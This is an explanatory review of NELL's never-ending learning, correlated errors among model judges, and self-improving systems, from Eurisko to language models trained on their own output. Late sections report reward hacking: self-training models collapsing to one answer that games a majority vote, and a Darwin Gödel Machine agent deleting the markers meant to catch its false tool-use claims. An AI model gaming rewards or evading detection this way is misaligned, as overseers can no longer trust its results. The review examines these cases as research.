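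When nine models judged other models' written answers without an answer key, all nine favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, the smaller Qwen scored 41% and Llama 51%.

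### Newer and stronger models

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that decide which of two responses is better. They started with ten judges, made from five small models with two prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was $\bar\rho = 0.21$. A common formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

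By this formula, the ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

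The 2014 formula for independent errors would underestimate the error rate of such a panel. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 8% of items. If their errors were independent, any two would be wrong together on 0.64% of items. At 7.7 times that rate, they are wrong together on 4.9%. Each pair then agrees on 93.9% of items, and the formula estimates an error rate of 3.2%, less than half the true rate.

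Some of these shared errors could be mistakes in the answer key, since judges that all answered a mislabelled item correctly would all be marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among the ten weaker judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of items, so a few bad labels would make little difference. Label errors could matter much more for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time.

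Other recent papers also found that models' errors are correlated. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

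Asking the same model repeatedly helps even less when it makes a systematic mistake. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 fairly small models 529 questions that call for rough numerical estimates. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. Independent, unbiased answers would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. About 91% of the variance in the errors came from mistakes shared by all of a model's answers to a question.

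The researchers then let copies of each model see each other's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a group had shrunk by 93%, but the shared part of the error had hardly changed, so the narrow spread would have been a misleading sign of accuracy. Some measures of disagreement can't distinguish shared error from correct agreement. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that one such measure, vote entropy, is zero whether a panel is unanimously right or unanimously wrong.

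Adding different models to a panel of judges can help, but only up to a point. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six strong ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strong judges from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3%.

### What a small answer key adds

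A modest number of trusted labels can remove much of the uncertainty. In the toxic-comment example, suppose people check a sample and establish that the panel catches at least 90% of toxic comments and clears at least 90% of harmless ones. Chen and colleagues' bounds then put the true share of toxic comments between 22% and 33%, without assuming anything about how the models' errors are related.

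Researchers can also use labels to measure how models' errors depend on one another. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) used half the items in four benchmarks to estimate how the errors of 28 models were related, then predicted how committees of those models would do on the other half. Their predictions accounted for 97% of the variation in the committees' losses, compared with 84% when they assumed the errors were independent.

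The labels must come from a random sample. A sample of 100, like those the team judged in 2010, is large enough to detect a failing category, but not to measure rare mistakes that several classifiers share.

NELL's team could probably have done a check of this size. In 2014, collecting 100 labels for each of NELL's 607 predicates would have taken 60,700 labels, fewer than the 85,088 corrections people had already given it. Those corrections couldn't show how often NELL was wrong, because nearly all of them were of errors that people had noticed. Labeling a random sample would have let the team estimate the error rate, though they would have had to repeat it as NELL's beliefs changed.

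## What could NELL not change, and why did its progress slow?

Learning changed a large part of NELL, but other parts stayed as the programmers had written them. Mitchell and colleagues describe these as "cast in stone", and their example is the procedure for detecting noun phrases. The table sorts NELL's main parts by who could change them:

| Part of NELL | Who could change it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
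| Beliefs and their confidence | NELL | People also deleted some |
| Text patterns, page templates, classifier weights, embeddings | NELL | People chose the kinds of evidence |
| Inference rules | NELL, at first with human approval | Only if-then rules of a restricted form |
| Relations | NELL, with human approval | Only between existing categories |
| Categories | People | NELL could add members but not categories |
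| Noun-phrase detection | People | The same procedure for every category |
| Format of beliefs | People | No methods for handling time or space |
| Learning algorithms | People | NELL supplied only their training data |
| The Knowledge Integrator's procedure | People | Included the cutoff for promotion |
| Choice of what to work on | People | NELL kept working on finished categories |

NELL could not change the procedure its Integrator used to check candidates, but the results could still change over time. The Integrator checked candidates against NELL's beliefs and constraints, and both grew, so it could reject a candidate in 2017 that it would have accepted in 2010.

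The format of NELL's beliefs limited it in a different way. NELL had no method for working out when a belief was true, and reading more pages would not have given it one.

### Why growth slowed in 2014

The slowdown in high-confidence beliefs that Mitchell and colleagues reported in 2015 did not last, and the 2018 version of their article leaves it out. NELL gained roughly 1,130 high-confidence beliefs a day up to November 2014 and 1,870 a day from then until July 2017, an increase of about 65%. The gain per iteration more than quadrupled, partly because iterations lengthened from about two days to about 5.4. An explanation of the slowdown therefore also has to allow for a moderate recovery.

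The team first attributed the slowdown to some categories, such as countries, being full. This must be right for small categories, but it cannot explain a slowdown in large ones, such as people or companies.

The team says new predicates helped, as expected if full categories were the main problem. The ontology grew from 607 predicates in 2014 to 754 in 2017, when NELL held an average of about 5,050 high-confidence beliefs per predicate. At that average, the 147 additional predicates would account for about 743,000 of the 1.81 million beliefs gained, or 41%. The true share was probably smaller, because 134 of the 147 were relations, and relations had far fewer beliefs than categories in the only breakdown the team published, from 2010.

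The 2018 article partly credits the continued growth to OntExt, NELL's own relation finder. But both versions of the article report that OntExt had added 62 relations, so unless the team failed to update the figure, it added none in between. NELL could still have been adding facts to OntExt's earlier relations, but people must have supplied most or all of the new relations.

The team's second explanation was that the remaining facts appeared too rarely for a program that relied on repetition. The terms NELL classified as emotions early on included "gladness" and "loneliness", while later ones included "incredible lightness", "cavilingness" and "nonopprobriousness".

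A simple model shows how this can produce a ceiling. Suppose the most common fact of some kind has $M$ mentions in the page collection, the second has $M/2$, and the fact at rank $r$ has $M/r$. The reader recognizes a share $s$ of all mentions and accepts a fact when it has recognized $t$ of them. It can then find facts down to rank

$$r = \frac{sM}{t}.$$

With $M = 100{,}000$, $s = 0.2$ and $t = 4$, the reader finds 5,000 facts. If it learns more wordings and $s$ doubles, it finds 10,000. Even a reader that recognizes every mention stops at 25,000, because the other facts have fewer than four mentions each. The numbers are invented, and NELL counted distinct patterns rather than mentions, but the model shows two ways to raise this limit. More pages would raise $M$, as the larger collection of 2017 did. A reader that could reliably judge a fact from a single mention would lower $t$ to 1 and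 could find 100,000 facts.

NELL could raise $s$ by learning, but $t$ depended largely on the Integrator's rules, which NELL could not change. A fact was therefore "too rare" only relative to those rules.

The team worked on the problem of single mentions with a separate program, micro-NELL, which analysed individual sentences using NELL's beliefs as background knowledge. According to Carnegie Mellon University, micro-NELL had learned that a place, a political office and a person in a row, as in "Pittsburgh mayor Peduto", usually mean that the person holds the office. Using this pattern required the category of each word, which NELL could often supply. In 2018, the team still listed adding such methods to NELL as future work, so there is no comparison of NELL with and without them.

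Fixed components could also have slowed NELL in other ways. Mitchell and colleagues say that its weak reasoning methods already limited its competence, and that it got better at extracting facts when they added the Learned Embeddings module. Both points suggest that the design limited NELL, but neither shows that it caused the 2014 slowdown. They describe a plateau caused by fixed parts as a risk, but do not report that NELL had reached one.

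The last possible cause of the slowdown is NELL's poor monitoring of its own progress. It kept looking for countries after a year of finding no useful new ones. This wasted computing time but may not have greatly reduced the number of beliefs added per iteration, since the prototype limited promotions for each predicate separately, so a full category didn't reduce how many beliefs could be promoted in others. Better monitoring would mainly have shortened the iterations, unless NELL had also used it to decide what to read. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, for instance, that NELL could have collected new pages about things for which it had only low-confidence beliefs.

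### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could start by comparing NELL's lists with complete ones. If NELL has every country, that category is full. If it lacks thousands of the world's cities, researchers could search its page collection for the missing names. Names that hardly occur there were too rare for NELL, which relied on repetition. If a name occurs often, they could trace it through the program to see whether the noun-phrase detector missed it, the modules failed to propose it, or the Integrator rejected it.

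The team could have tested the effect of monitoring by running two copies of NELL on the same computers and pages. One would continue as before, and the other would skip categories that were already full and spend the time elsewhere. The difference in correct beliefs gained per day would show how much the wasted effort had slowed NELL's learning.

Mitchell and colleagues reported no such tests. They proposed remedies for several causes at once: self-monitoring, a much larger ontology, methods for reading single sentences, and new sources such as images, Twitter and other languages. Carnegie Mellon University reported that unpublished Spanish and Portuguese versions were already working fairly well.

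### Would opening more parts to learning prevent a plateau?

Mitchell and colleagues recommend what they call pervasive plasticity, making as much of a learner's behaviour as possible open to learning. Otherwise, they argue, the learner may reach a point where it can improve further only by changing a part it cannot modify. They also ask what architecture would guarantee that a learner can keep improving by modifying itself, without reaching a plateau. They divide this into two questions, whether the learner has the operations to make the right changes and whether it would find those changes with a practical amount of computation and experience.

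In 2019, after NELL had stopped, Mitchell and colleagues sketched a way to state the problem formally. They described a learning agent as

$$A = \langle S, E, M, F, G, L \rangle,$$

with sensors $S$, effectors $E$ (the means by which it acts), memory units $M$, functions $F$, a graph $G$ of how data flows between them, and a learning mechanism $L$. They then treated $L$ as an agent too, one that observes and changes the rest of $A$:

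$$L = \langle S_L, E_L, M_L, F_L, G_L \rangle.$$

In NELL, $M$ was the knowledge base and $F$ was the thousands of reading and inference functions. The learning mechanism, $L$, could change both, but people decided how the modules were connected, and only people could change $L$. The formal sketch may have the same limit, because $L$ has no learning mechanism of its own, so the method of learning stays fixed unless $L$ can act on itself.

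The 2018 article suggests one way to expand the range of relations in NELL's ontology. Learned Embeddings represented each relation as a matrix, so NELL could in principle have treated every matrix as a possible relation. It could then have moved gradually from one relation to another instead of choosing from a list that people had approved. But it would still have needed a way to tell which matrices stood for relations worth learning.

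Letting a learner change more of itself removes one cause of plateaus. It doesn't help when the learner has already found every member of a category, and it helps with other limits only if the learner can find good changes and recognize that they are good.

Finding better designs can take a long time. If NELL could switch ten features of its own design on or off, it would have 1,024 possible designs. Testing them one after another, for ten iterations each at two days per iteration, would take about 56 years. A sensible search would skip most of them, but NELL would have had to learn which ones to skip from very few trials.

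Recognizing a good change is even harder for a learner without an answer key. Suppose NELL could lower the Integrator's cutoff and judged the change by the number of beliefs promoted. Under the prototype's formula, a candidate needed four text patterns to pass a cutoff of 0.9 but would need only two to pass 0.7. The knowledge base would grow quickly, but NELL would not read any better. If NELL instead judged changes by how often its modules agreed, it might remove the module that disagreed most, which could be the only one whose errors were independent of the others'.

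The team could have prevented this by keeping a set of human labels that NELL could neither train on nor alter. It could then have let NELL modify its noun-phrase detector and kept only the versions that did better on those labels. But such a test covers only what people include in it. If the labels included rivers and cities but not drugs, a version that improved on the first two could do worse on drugs without anyone noticing.

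SOAR, an architecture for general problem solving from the 1980s, shows that good self-monitoring may not be enough either. SOAR treated every problem as a search and recognized four kinds of impasse, such as having no available next step or no clear best one. It resolved each kind with a built-in method, then learned a rule to avoid similar impasses. Mitchell and colleagues, who used SOAR as a case study in 2019, judged that it could detect and address every need for learning. This worked well when SOAR had exact descriptions of what its actions did and what counted as success. But people could not describe a robot's actions accurately enough, perception was hard to express as a search, and SOAR did not fully cope with the scale of chess.

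### Eurisko, which could change its own heuristics

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko had much more freedom to change itself than NELL did. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat explains that he built it to overcome the limits of his earlier program AM, which looked for new mathematical concepts by modifying short pieces of code. At first, many of the results were useful concepts. As AM built concepts out of earlier ones, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same modifications rarely produced anything useful. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, write that AM's ultimate limitation seemed to be that it couldn't discover new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the fields it had opened up. Haase, in *Discovery Systems* (1987), notes that AM caused a stir but did not lead to a generation of automated super-mathematicians.

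Eurisko therefore stored its heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so that heuristics could modify heuristics. The first results were terrible, because a heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, one for when to act and one for what to do, and a random change to either usually broke it. Lenat gradually divided the blocks into many small, specialized fields, and the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. Changes then produced useful heuristics much more often. Eurisko also learned to define new kinds of field, about one for every seven heuristics it found. So unlike NELL, it could extend the format of its own knowledge, but only after Lenat had redesigned that format to suit the kinds of changes it made.

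Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules for designing fleets of spaceships. It simulated battles, compared the winning and losing fleets, and turned the differences into design rules. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organizers had changed the rules. Unlike NELL, Eurisko could test a new idea by simulating a battle. The test was only as good as the simulation, and Lenat says Eurisko found loopholes in the game's rules that had little relevance to real naval design. He also went through the results about every 12 hours, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones, and gave himself 60% of the credit for the win.

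Greater freedom to change itself did not always help Eurisko. Lenat let it modify its own control code to improve it, but he reports that this "always resulted in bugs". In mathematics, it considered about 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours and found 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought the field might be too well explored, or that he might have organized Eurisko's mathematical knowledge too rigidly.

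One of the first heuristics Eurisko created soon received nearly the highest possible rating. Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic produced a valuable conjecture. Eurisko's rules had access to all its code, so they could also have changed any safeguard he wrote there. To make the ratings reliable again, he finally set aside a small part of the program that the rules could not change, which made Eurisko less able to change itself.

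Lenat's 1983 paper describes AM's decline and warns that Eurisko would run into trouble unless it kept adding new kinds of field, but it does not report that Eurisko had levelled off. The claim that he expected an early plateau comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who also say he never let the program run for a sustained period. By his own account, Eurisko used 1,300 hours of computing time on fleets and about ten times as much on circuit design. But the fleet work, at least, consisted mainly of overnight runs that he edited in the morning. These hours do not show how Eurisko would have done if he had left it alone for years.

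### Bounded and recursive self-improvement

Eric Nivel, Kristinn Thórisson and colleagues used the term "bounded recursive self-improvement", in a 2013 paper of that name, for a system that keeps improving itself after it leaves the laboratory, within limits its designers have set. Their system started from a small seed of knowledge, built models of itself and its environment, and used priorities to choose which lines of reasoning to pursue. They tested whether it could learn to hold a spoken dialogue by watching people do so.

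Roman Yampolskiy set a stricter standard in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015). He distinguished ordinary self-improvement, in which a program tunes or adapts itself within a given method, from recursive self-improvement, in which it can repeatedly replace its original algorithm with a completely different one. Each new version should be better than the original at producing the next.

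By Yampolskiy's definition, NELL improved itself but not recursively, because its learning algorithms changed only when people replaced them. NELL comes closer to Nivel and Thórisson's 2013 definition because it improved over years of operation within limits its designers had set. But it lacked two important features of their system: it had no working model of its own abilities, and it did not choose where to direct its effort.

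Eurisko came closer to what Yampolskiy describes, since it could change the heuristics that produced other heuristics. But its attempts to rewrite its control code failed, and Lenat's protected code limited what else it could change, so it too is a better example of bounded self-improvement.

### Mitchell's own lessons

In 2017, Mitchell gave a workshop talk announced as "NELL: Lessons and Future Directions". His slides present coupled training and learned rules as NELL's two main ideas, and the relationship between consistency and correctness as the core problem.

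The 2018 article draws four recommendations from the experience. A never-ending learner should train many linked tasks together, learn new constraints, extend its representation of the world, and take on tasks from easiest to hardest. The evidence for these is uneven. Coupled learners did better than uncoupled ones in direct comparisons, but the team never ran NELL with its tasks in a different order for comparison.

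In an earlier slide talk, *Raising a Computer*, which uses data up to November 2014, Mitchell listed what NELL lacked: deep understanding of single sentences, awareness of its current skill levels, an understanding of time, goals, and any grounding outside language. The talk also sets out a 12-stage curriculum in which self-reflection and self-directed activity come ninth and a robot body comes last. He described the approach as raising a computer over years "with some human guidance", so he presented human help as part of the method rather than a temporary flaw in it.

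The 2019 tutorial discussed how a learner might deal with a plateau. The learner could detect one by checking whether its parameters or consistency had stopped changing, though a learner that had settled on a consistent mistake would look much the same as one that had finished learning. The learner could then explore more widely, set itself a new task, change how it represented its knowledge, or ask people or other agents for help. The tutorial left open which kinds of self-reflection would be sufficient.

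By the end of the project, Mitchell had also come to favour a different architecture, deep neural networks. In the final report from Carnegie Mellon University, he called them particularly attractive because of their results and because they could combine many processing steps in one system and learn them together. Even the step that divides text into phrases could then be learned. In a later podcast, *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, he makes a similar point about AI as a whole, saying that people spent fifty years trying to write intelligent programs by hand before they discovered that training them was easier and more successful.

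## Do language models that train on their own output meet the same limits?

A language model learns facts without a list of categories to fill. In its first stage of training, it goes through an enormous amount of text and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next word. If the text reads "the capital of Kyrgyzstan is Bishkek", the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, which are typically billions of numbers, so that "Bishkek" becomes more probable after the words before it. Formally, the procedure reduces

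$$-\ln p(\text{next word} \mid \text{previous words}),$$

which is about 2.3 when the model gives the right word a probability of 10%, and about 0.1 when it gives it 90%.

Like NELL, a language model depends on repetition, because each mention of a fact changes its weights only slightly. But it has no separate entry for a city such as Bishkek. The same weights store facts, grammar and style, and they keep no record of which pages a fact came from. Reviewers could read through NELL's beliefs and delete the wrong ones, but they can't do this with a language model. The model may learn from its text that countries aren't birds, but no ontology enforces the rule.

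### A knowledge base drawn from a language model

In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built GPTKB, a knowledge base drawn entirely from a language model, to find out what the model had absorbed. They started with one name, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about him, each written as a subject, a relation and an object. They then asked about new names in the answers, such as MIT, and continued for ten rounds.

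*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with a stronger model, GPT-4.1. For the third version, *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) took the facts from GPT-5.1 and used the smaller GPT-5-mini to work out which names referred to the same thing.

| | Source | Facts | Running time | Cost | Judged true (automatic test) |
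|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NELL, July 2017 | Web pages | 3.81 million high-confidence | 7½ years | Unknown | No overall figure |
| GPTKB, 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 27 hours | $3,500 | 31% |
| GPTKB v1.5, 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 18 days | $14,136 | 75.5% |
| GPTKB 2.0, 2026 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 70 days | $6,992 | 92.8% |

In little more than a day, the first GPTKB collected 26 times as many facts as NELL had high-confidence beliefs. Hu and colleagues put its cost at $0.0001 per correct fact, compared with an earlier estimate of $0.01 to $0.15 for other automated projects. But their figure covers only the fees for using the model, not what OpenAI had already spent on training it, when most of the reading took place.

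The accuracy figures are harder to compare. For the first version, another language model checked each fact against five search results. It judged 31% true, 7% false and 61% plausible, meaning that the results were consistent with the fact but didn't state it, so the true share could be much higher than 31%. For GPTKB 2.0, an automatic judge rated 92.8% of the facts it checked as true, and people who judged 200 facts found 94.5% true. But the automatic judge saw a description of each subject. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that without the description, the share it judged true fell to 80%. Much of the apparent gain over v1.5 may therefore come from asking the judge clearer questions.

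Some of GPTKB's errors resemble NELL's. Both started with names as strings of characters, so neither could separate Munich the city from *Munich* the film. When Hu and colleagues treated every string as one thing, they got 365 members of the Eurozone. After they sorted out the names, they got 30, still more than the real 21. GPTKB also contains gaps that a coupling constraint could have exposed. In the first version, only 8,000 of 318,000 statements about spouses appeared in both directions, although being a spouse is always mutual.

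GPTKB is a snapshot. The model doesn't train on the facts it lists, so a wrong answer cannot change its weights. Developers do train models on their own output in other ways, and the methods differ most in what decides whether an output is good enough to learn from:

| Method | What checks the output | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on generated text | Nothing, unless people add a filter | The training procedure |
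| Rewarding the most common answer | The model's other answers | The questions, the voting rule and the training procedure |
| Rewarding answers that a program confirms | The result of running code | The types of task, the reward rules and the training procedure |
| Letting an agent rewrite its own code | Scores on a benchmark | The language model's weights, the benchmark and the rules of selection |

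### Training on generated text

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* on what they called "model collapse". Each model trained on text generated by the model before it. Rare material disappeared first, and after several rounds the output had little to do with the original text.

A simple calculation shows how errors can build up. Suppose a model only has to estimate an average from $n$ real measurements with variance $\sigma^2$. Its expected squared error is $\sigma^2/n$. The model then generates $n$ artificial measurements around its estimate, and a second model estimates the average from those alone. Each model adds its own sampling error to the errors it inherits, so the expected squared error of the model in position $t$ is

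$$t\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Later that year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that this depends on throwing the earlier data away. If each model trains on the original data plus everything generated since, the newest batch is only $1/t$ of the total, and its sampling error shifts the estimate by only $1/t$ as much. The expected squared error becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right),$$

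which never exceeds 1.65 times the first model's error. The hundredth model's error is 100 times the first model's if each batch replaces the last, but only 1.6 times if the data accumulate. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for linear regression and found that language models behaved similarly.

NELL kept its seed examples and its web pages throughout, and it still drifted. One reason is that the calculation assumes random errors, which push the estimate up as often as down. If every generated batch is off by the same amount $d$ in the same direction, keeping the old data gives a total error of

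$$d\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{t}\right).$$

This sum grows slowly, to about $4.2d$ at the hundredth model, but it has no upper limit. NELL's worst errors, such as classifying browser cookies as baked goods, were systematic in this way. NELL's web pages also had no labels, so keeping them didn't preserve the right answers. Until people began to add corrections, only the dozen seeds for each predicate did that.

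In 2025, Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found that selecting generated examples with a verifier, even an imperfect one, could prevent collapse. A developer can therefore use generated text without simply copying its errors into the next model, as long as the selection depends on something other than the model's own tendencies.

### Rewarding the most common answer

A popular way to train a model without an outside verifier is to treat its most common answer as correct. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each output a numerical reward and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. For each mathematics question, the model wrote 64 answers, and the most common one served as the label. Each answer used for training earned 1 if it matched the label and 0 if it didn't. Training used the test questions themselves but not their correct answers.

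This method raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to what the model reached when the researchers trained it with the correct answers.

The majority answer was right on only 37% of the AIME problems at the start, so part of that gain may come from the model learning to give its majority answer every time. But a model can also exceed the accuracy of its original majority vote. On another set of competition problems, a smaller model's single answers ended up more than 20 percentage points more accurate than that vote.

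Zuo and colleagues explain the success partly by what they call a lucky hit. Suppose the right answer is 12, but the model writes 7 twice, 12 once and seven other numbers once each. The vote wrongly picks 7, but the seven other wrong answers still get a reward of 0, as they should, so seven of the ten rewards are correct. On the AIME problems, 92% of the rewards were correct at the start.

This percentage makes the training signal look better than it is. In the example, the only answer that earns a reward is wrong, so training makes the model more likely to say 7. The model more plausibly improved by learning useful steps from the questions where the vote was right and applying them elsewhere. Its gains did carry over to benchmarks it hadn't trained on.

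The method also worked less well where the model knew less. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 45 points on the easiest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, but 17 on the hardest. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, six models' scores changed by −1.4 to +4.9 points. When there are only a few options, wrong answers match each other more often, so there are fewer lucky hits.

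### When the vote goes wrong

Zuo and colleagues suggested that the method could allow "unbounded lifelong learning", but a month later Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) reported a limit. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a similar reward on much larger sets of questions. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained with the correct answers, and at its peak its accuracy was roughly double the original on three separate tests.

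On DAPO, a set of 17,398 fairly difficult problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. Each step used 16 problems, so the peak came before the model had gone through the set once. As accuracy fell, the reward the model gave itself suddenly rose. After the collapse, the model answered almost every problem with nearly random text followed by the same final answer.

Under this reward, a model can score perfectly by giving the same answer to every problem, because identical answers always win the vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example. In a problem about preparing a sucrose solution, a small model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel, after deriving the right formula. Both answers earned the full reward because all the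 model's attempts agreed. Two classifiers that accept every phrase as a city would also agree perfectly.

A wrong answer can also take over a single question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under this kind of reward, the probability of the answer that the model initially favours approaches 1, whether or not it is right. Suppose a wrong answer starts with 40% of the votes and the right one with 35%. If each round of training doubles the odds of the winner, the shares change as follows:

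| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% |
| Right answer | 35% | 25% | 16% | 9% |

Training a language model on labels chosen by its own vote resembles NELL's drift more than model collapse does. The labels depend on the model's earlier errors, and training on the labels makes those errors more common. In the error-feedback model, the vote raises $k$.

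The remedies that Shafayat and colleagues tested fit this explanation. They took labels from the original model and never updated them, so later mistakes could not change the labels. Training became much more stable. In a direct comparison, the model did about as well as with updated labels, although Zuo and colleagues had argued that better models would produce better labels and so keep improving.

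Training on only the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse. A set of correct answers to 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, was enough to show when to stop training. Stopping early preserves the model's gains but doesn't let it keep improving.

Later methods add checks from outside the vote. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an external tool can overrule a popular wrong answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reviews other methods, which compare answers to related questions or use a slowly changing teacher model. These work somewhat like NELL's coupling constraints, but according to the survey, agreement still does not independently guarantee that an answer is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, the field still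 lacked a formal account of when labels of this kind are reliable.

### Letting a program check the answers

For some tasks, a computer can check an answer exactly. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a model that makes up its own programming exercises and learns from solving them. Each exercise involves a short program, an input and an output. The model gets two of these and has to supply the third. It might have to predict what a program returns for the input 5, find an input that makes the program return 12, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. Software then runs the code to check the answer.

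The model also earns a reward for inventing useful exercises. If it solves an exercise in a share $s$ of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1,\\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1.\end{cases}$$

An exercise that the model solves a quarter of the time therefore gets a reward of 0.75, while one that it always or never solves gets none. A reward like this could have steered NELL away from categories it had already filled, if NELL could have measured its success rate.

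*Absolute Zero* used no outside training exercises, while some comparison models used hundreds of thousands. A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way gained 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests, although its exercises were all in programming. The "zero" refers only to the last stage of training. The model had already learned from a large body of human text and code, so it started with far more than NELL's dozen examples per predicate.

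The check here doesn't depend on the model's predictions. If the model predicts that a program returns 12 and it returns 10, repeating the wrong answer confidently won't change the result. For this type of error, $k$ should be close to zero. NELL had no comparable way to test claims such as "persistent cookies are baked goods."

Running code gives an exact check on some answers, which is a large advantage, but it doesn't extend to everything a language model does. It can't settle most of the questions that NELL dealt with, such as who plays for which team. Even when it confirms that an answer fits the exercise, it doesn't show that the exercise is worth learning from, so the model could become very good at a narrow class of puzzles that earn high rewards.

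### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a language model plus a program that lets it open files, run commands and try again after a failure. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) let agents change this program while the model's weights stayed fixed. The system is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The 2025 system tests changes instead of proving that they help.

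The system starts with one agent and an archive. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, lets it modify a copy of its own code, and tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, and later rounds may build on it. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%.

Two comparison runs suggest why. In one, the agent that wrote the modifications stayed the same throughout, so better coding agents could not become better modifiers, and the system didn't keep improving. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest agent, and it made very little progress. An early change that looks useless or even harmful may lead to something useful later, and the archive keeps it available.

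The first comparison shows that the agent had learned to make more useful changes to itself, which NELL could not do. It is the best evidence from these four methods that improving the improver matters. But a better surrounding program can't give the model knowledge it lacks, and the agent could not retrain the model or redesign the test. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. This guides the search better but does not remove these limits.

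SWE-bench supplies a fairly independent check, since its tests come from real software projects. The check can fail if the agent has access to it. In one Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, the researchers asked the agent to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect these false claims. One of Eurisko's heuristics had earlier taken a similar shortcut by adding its own name to the list of discoverers.

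### Models that work on their successors

By 2026, language models had also begun to take over part of the work that people had done for NELL. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) stated that the most advanced models were contributing to the development of their successors. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe an experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* in which agents proposed and tested ways to train a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The agents did better than human researchers on that problem.

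A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models. For each behaviour, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours. Each method could run for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents could not train the small model on answers from a stronger one, and about three quarters of their methods used the small model's own output.

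This was therefore often training on generated text, but with a much stronger check than in the collapse experiments. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and the agents never saw the test questions. A method's score was the geometric mean, across those benchmarks, of the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that achieved 80% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The researchers also kept one benchmark hidden for each behaviour, and the best method beat the untrained model on all ten.

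When the agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements didn't carry over. Several different checks helped the agents for the same reason that several coupling constraints helped NELL.

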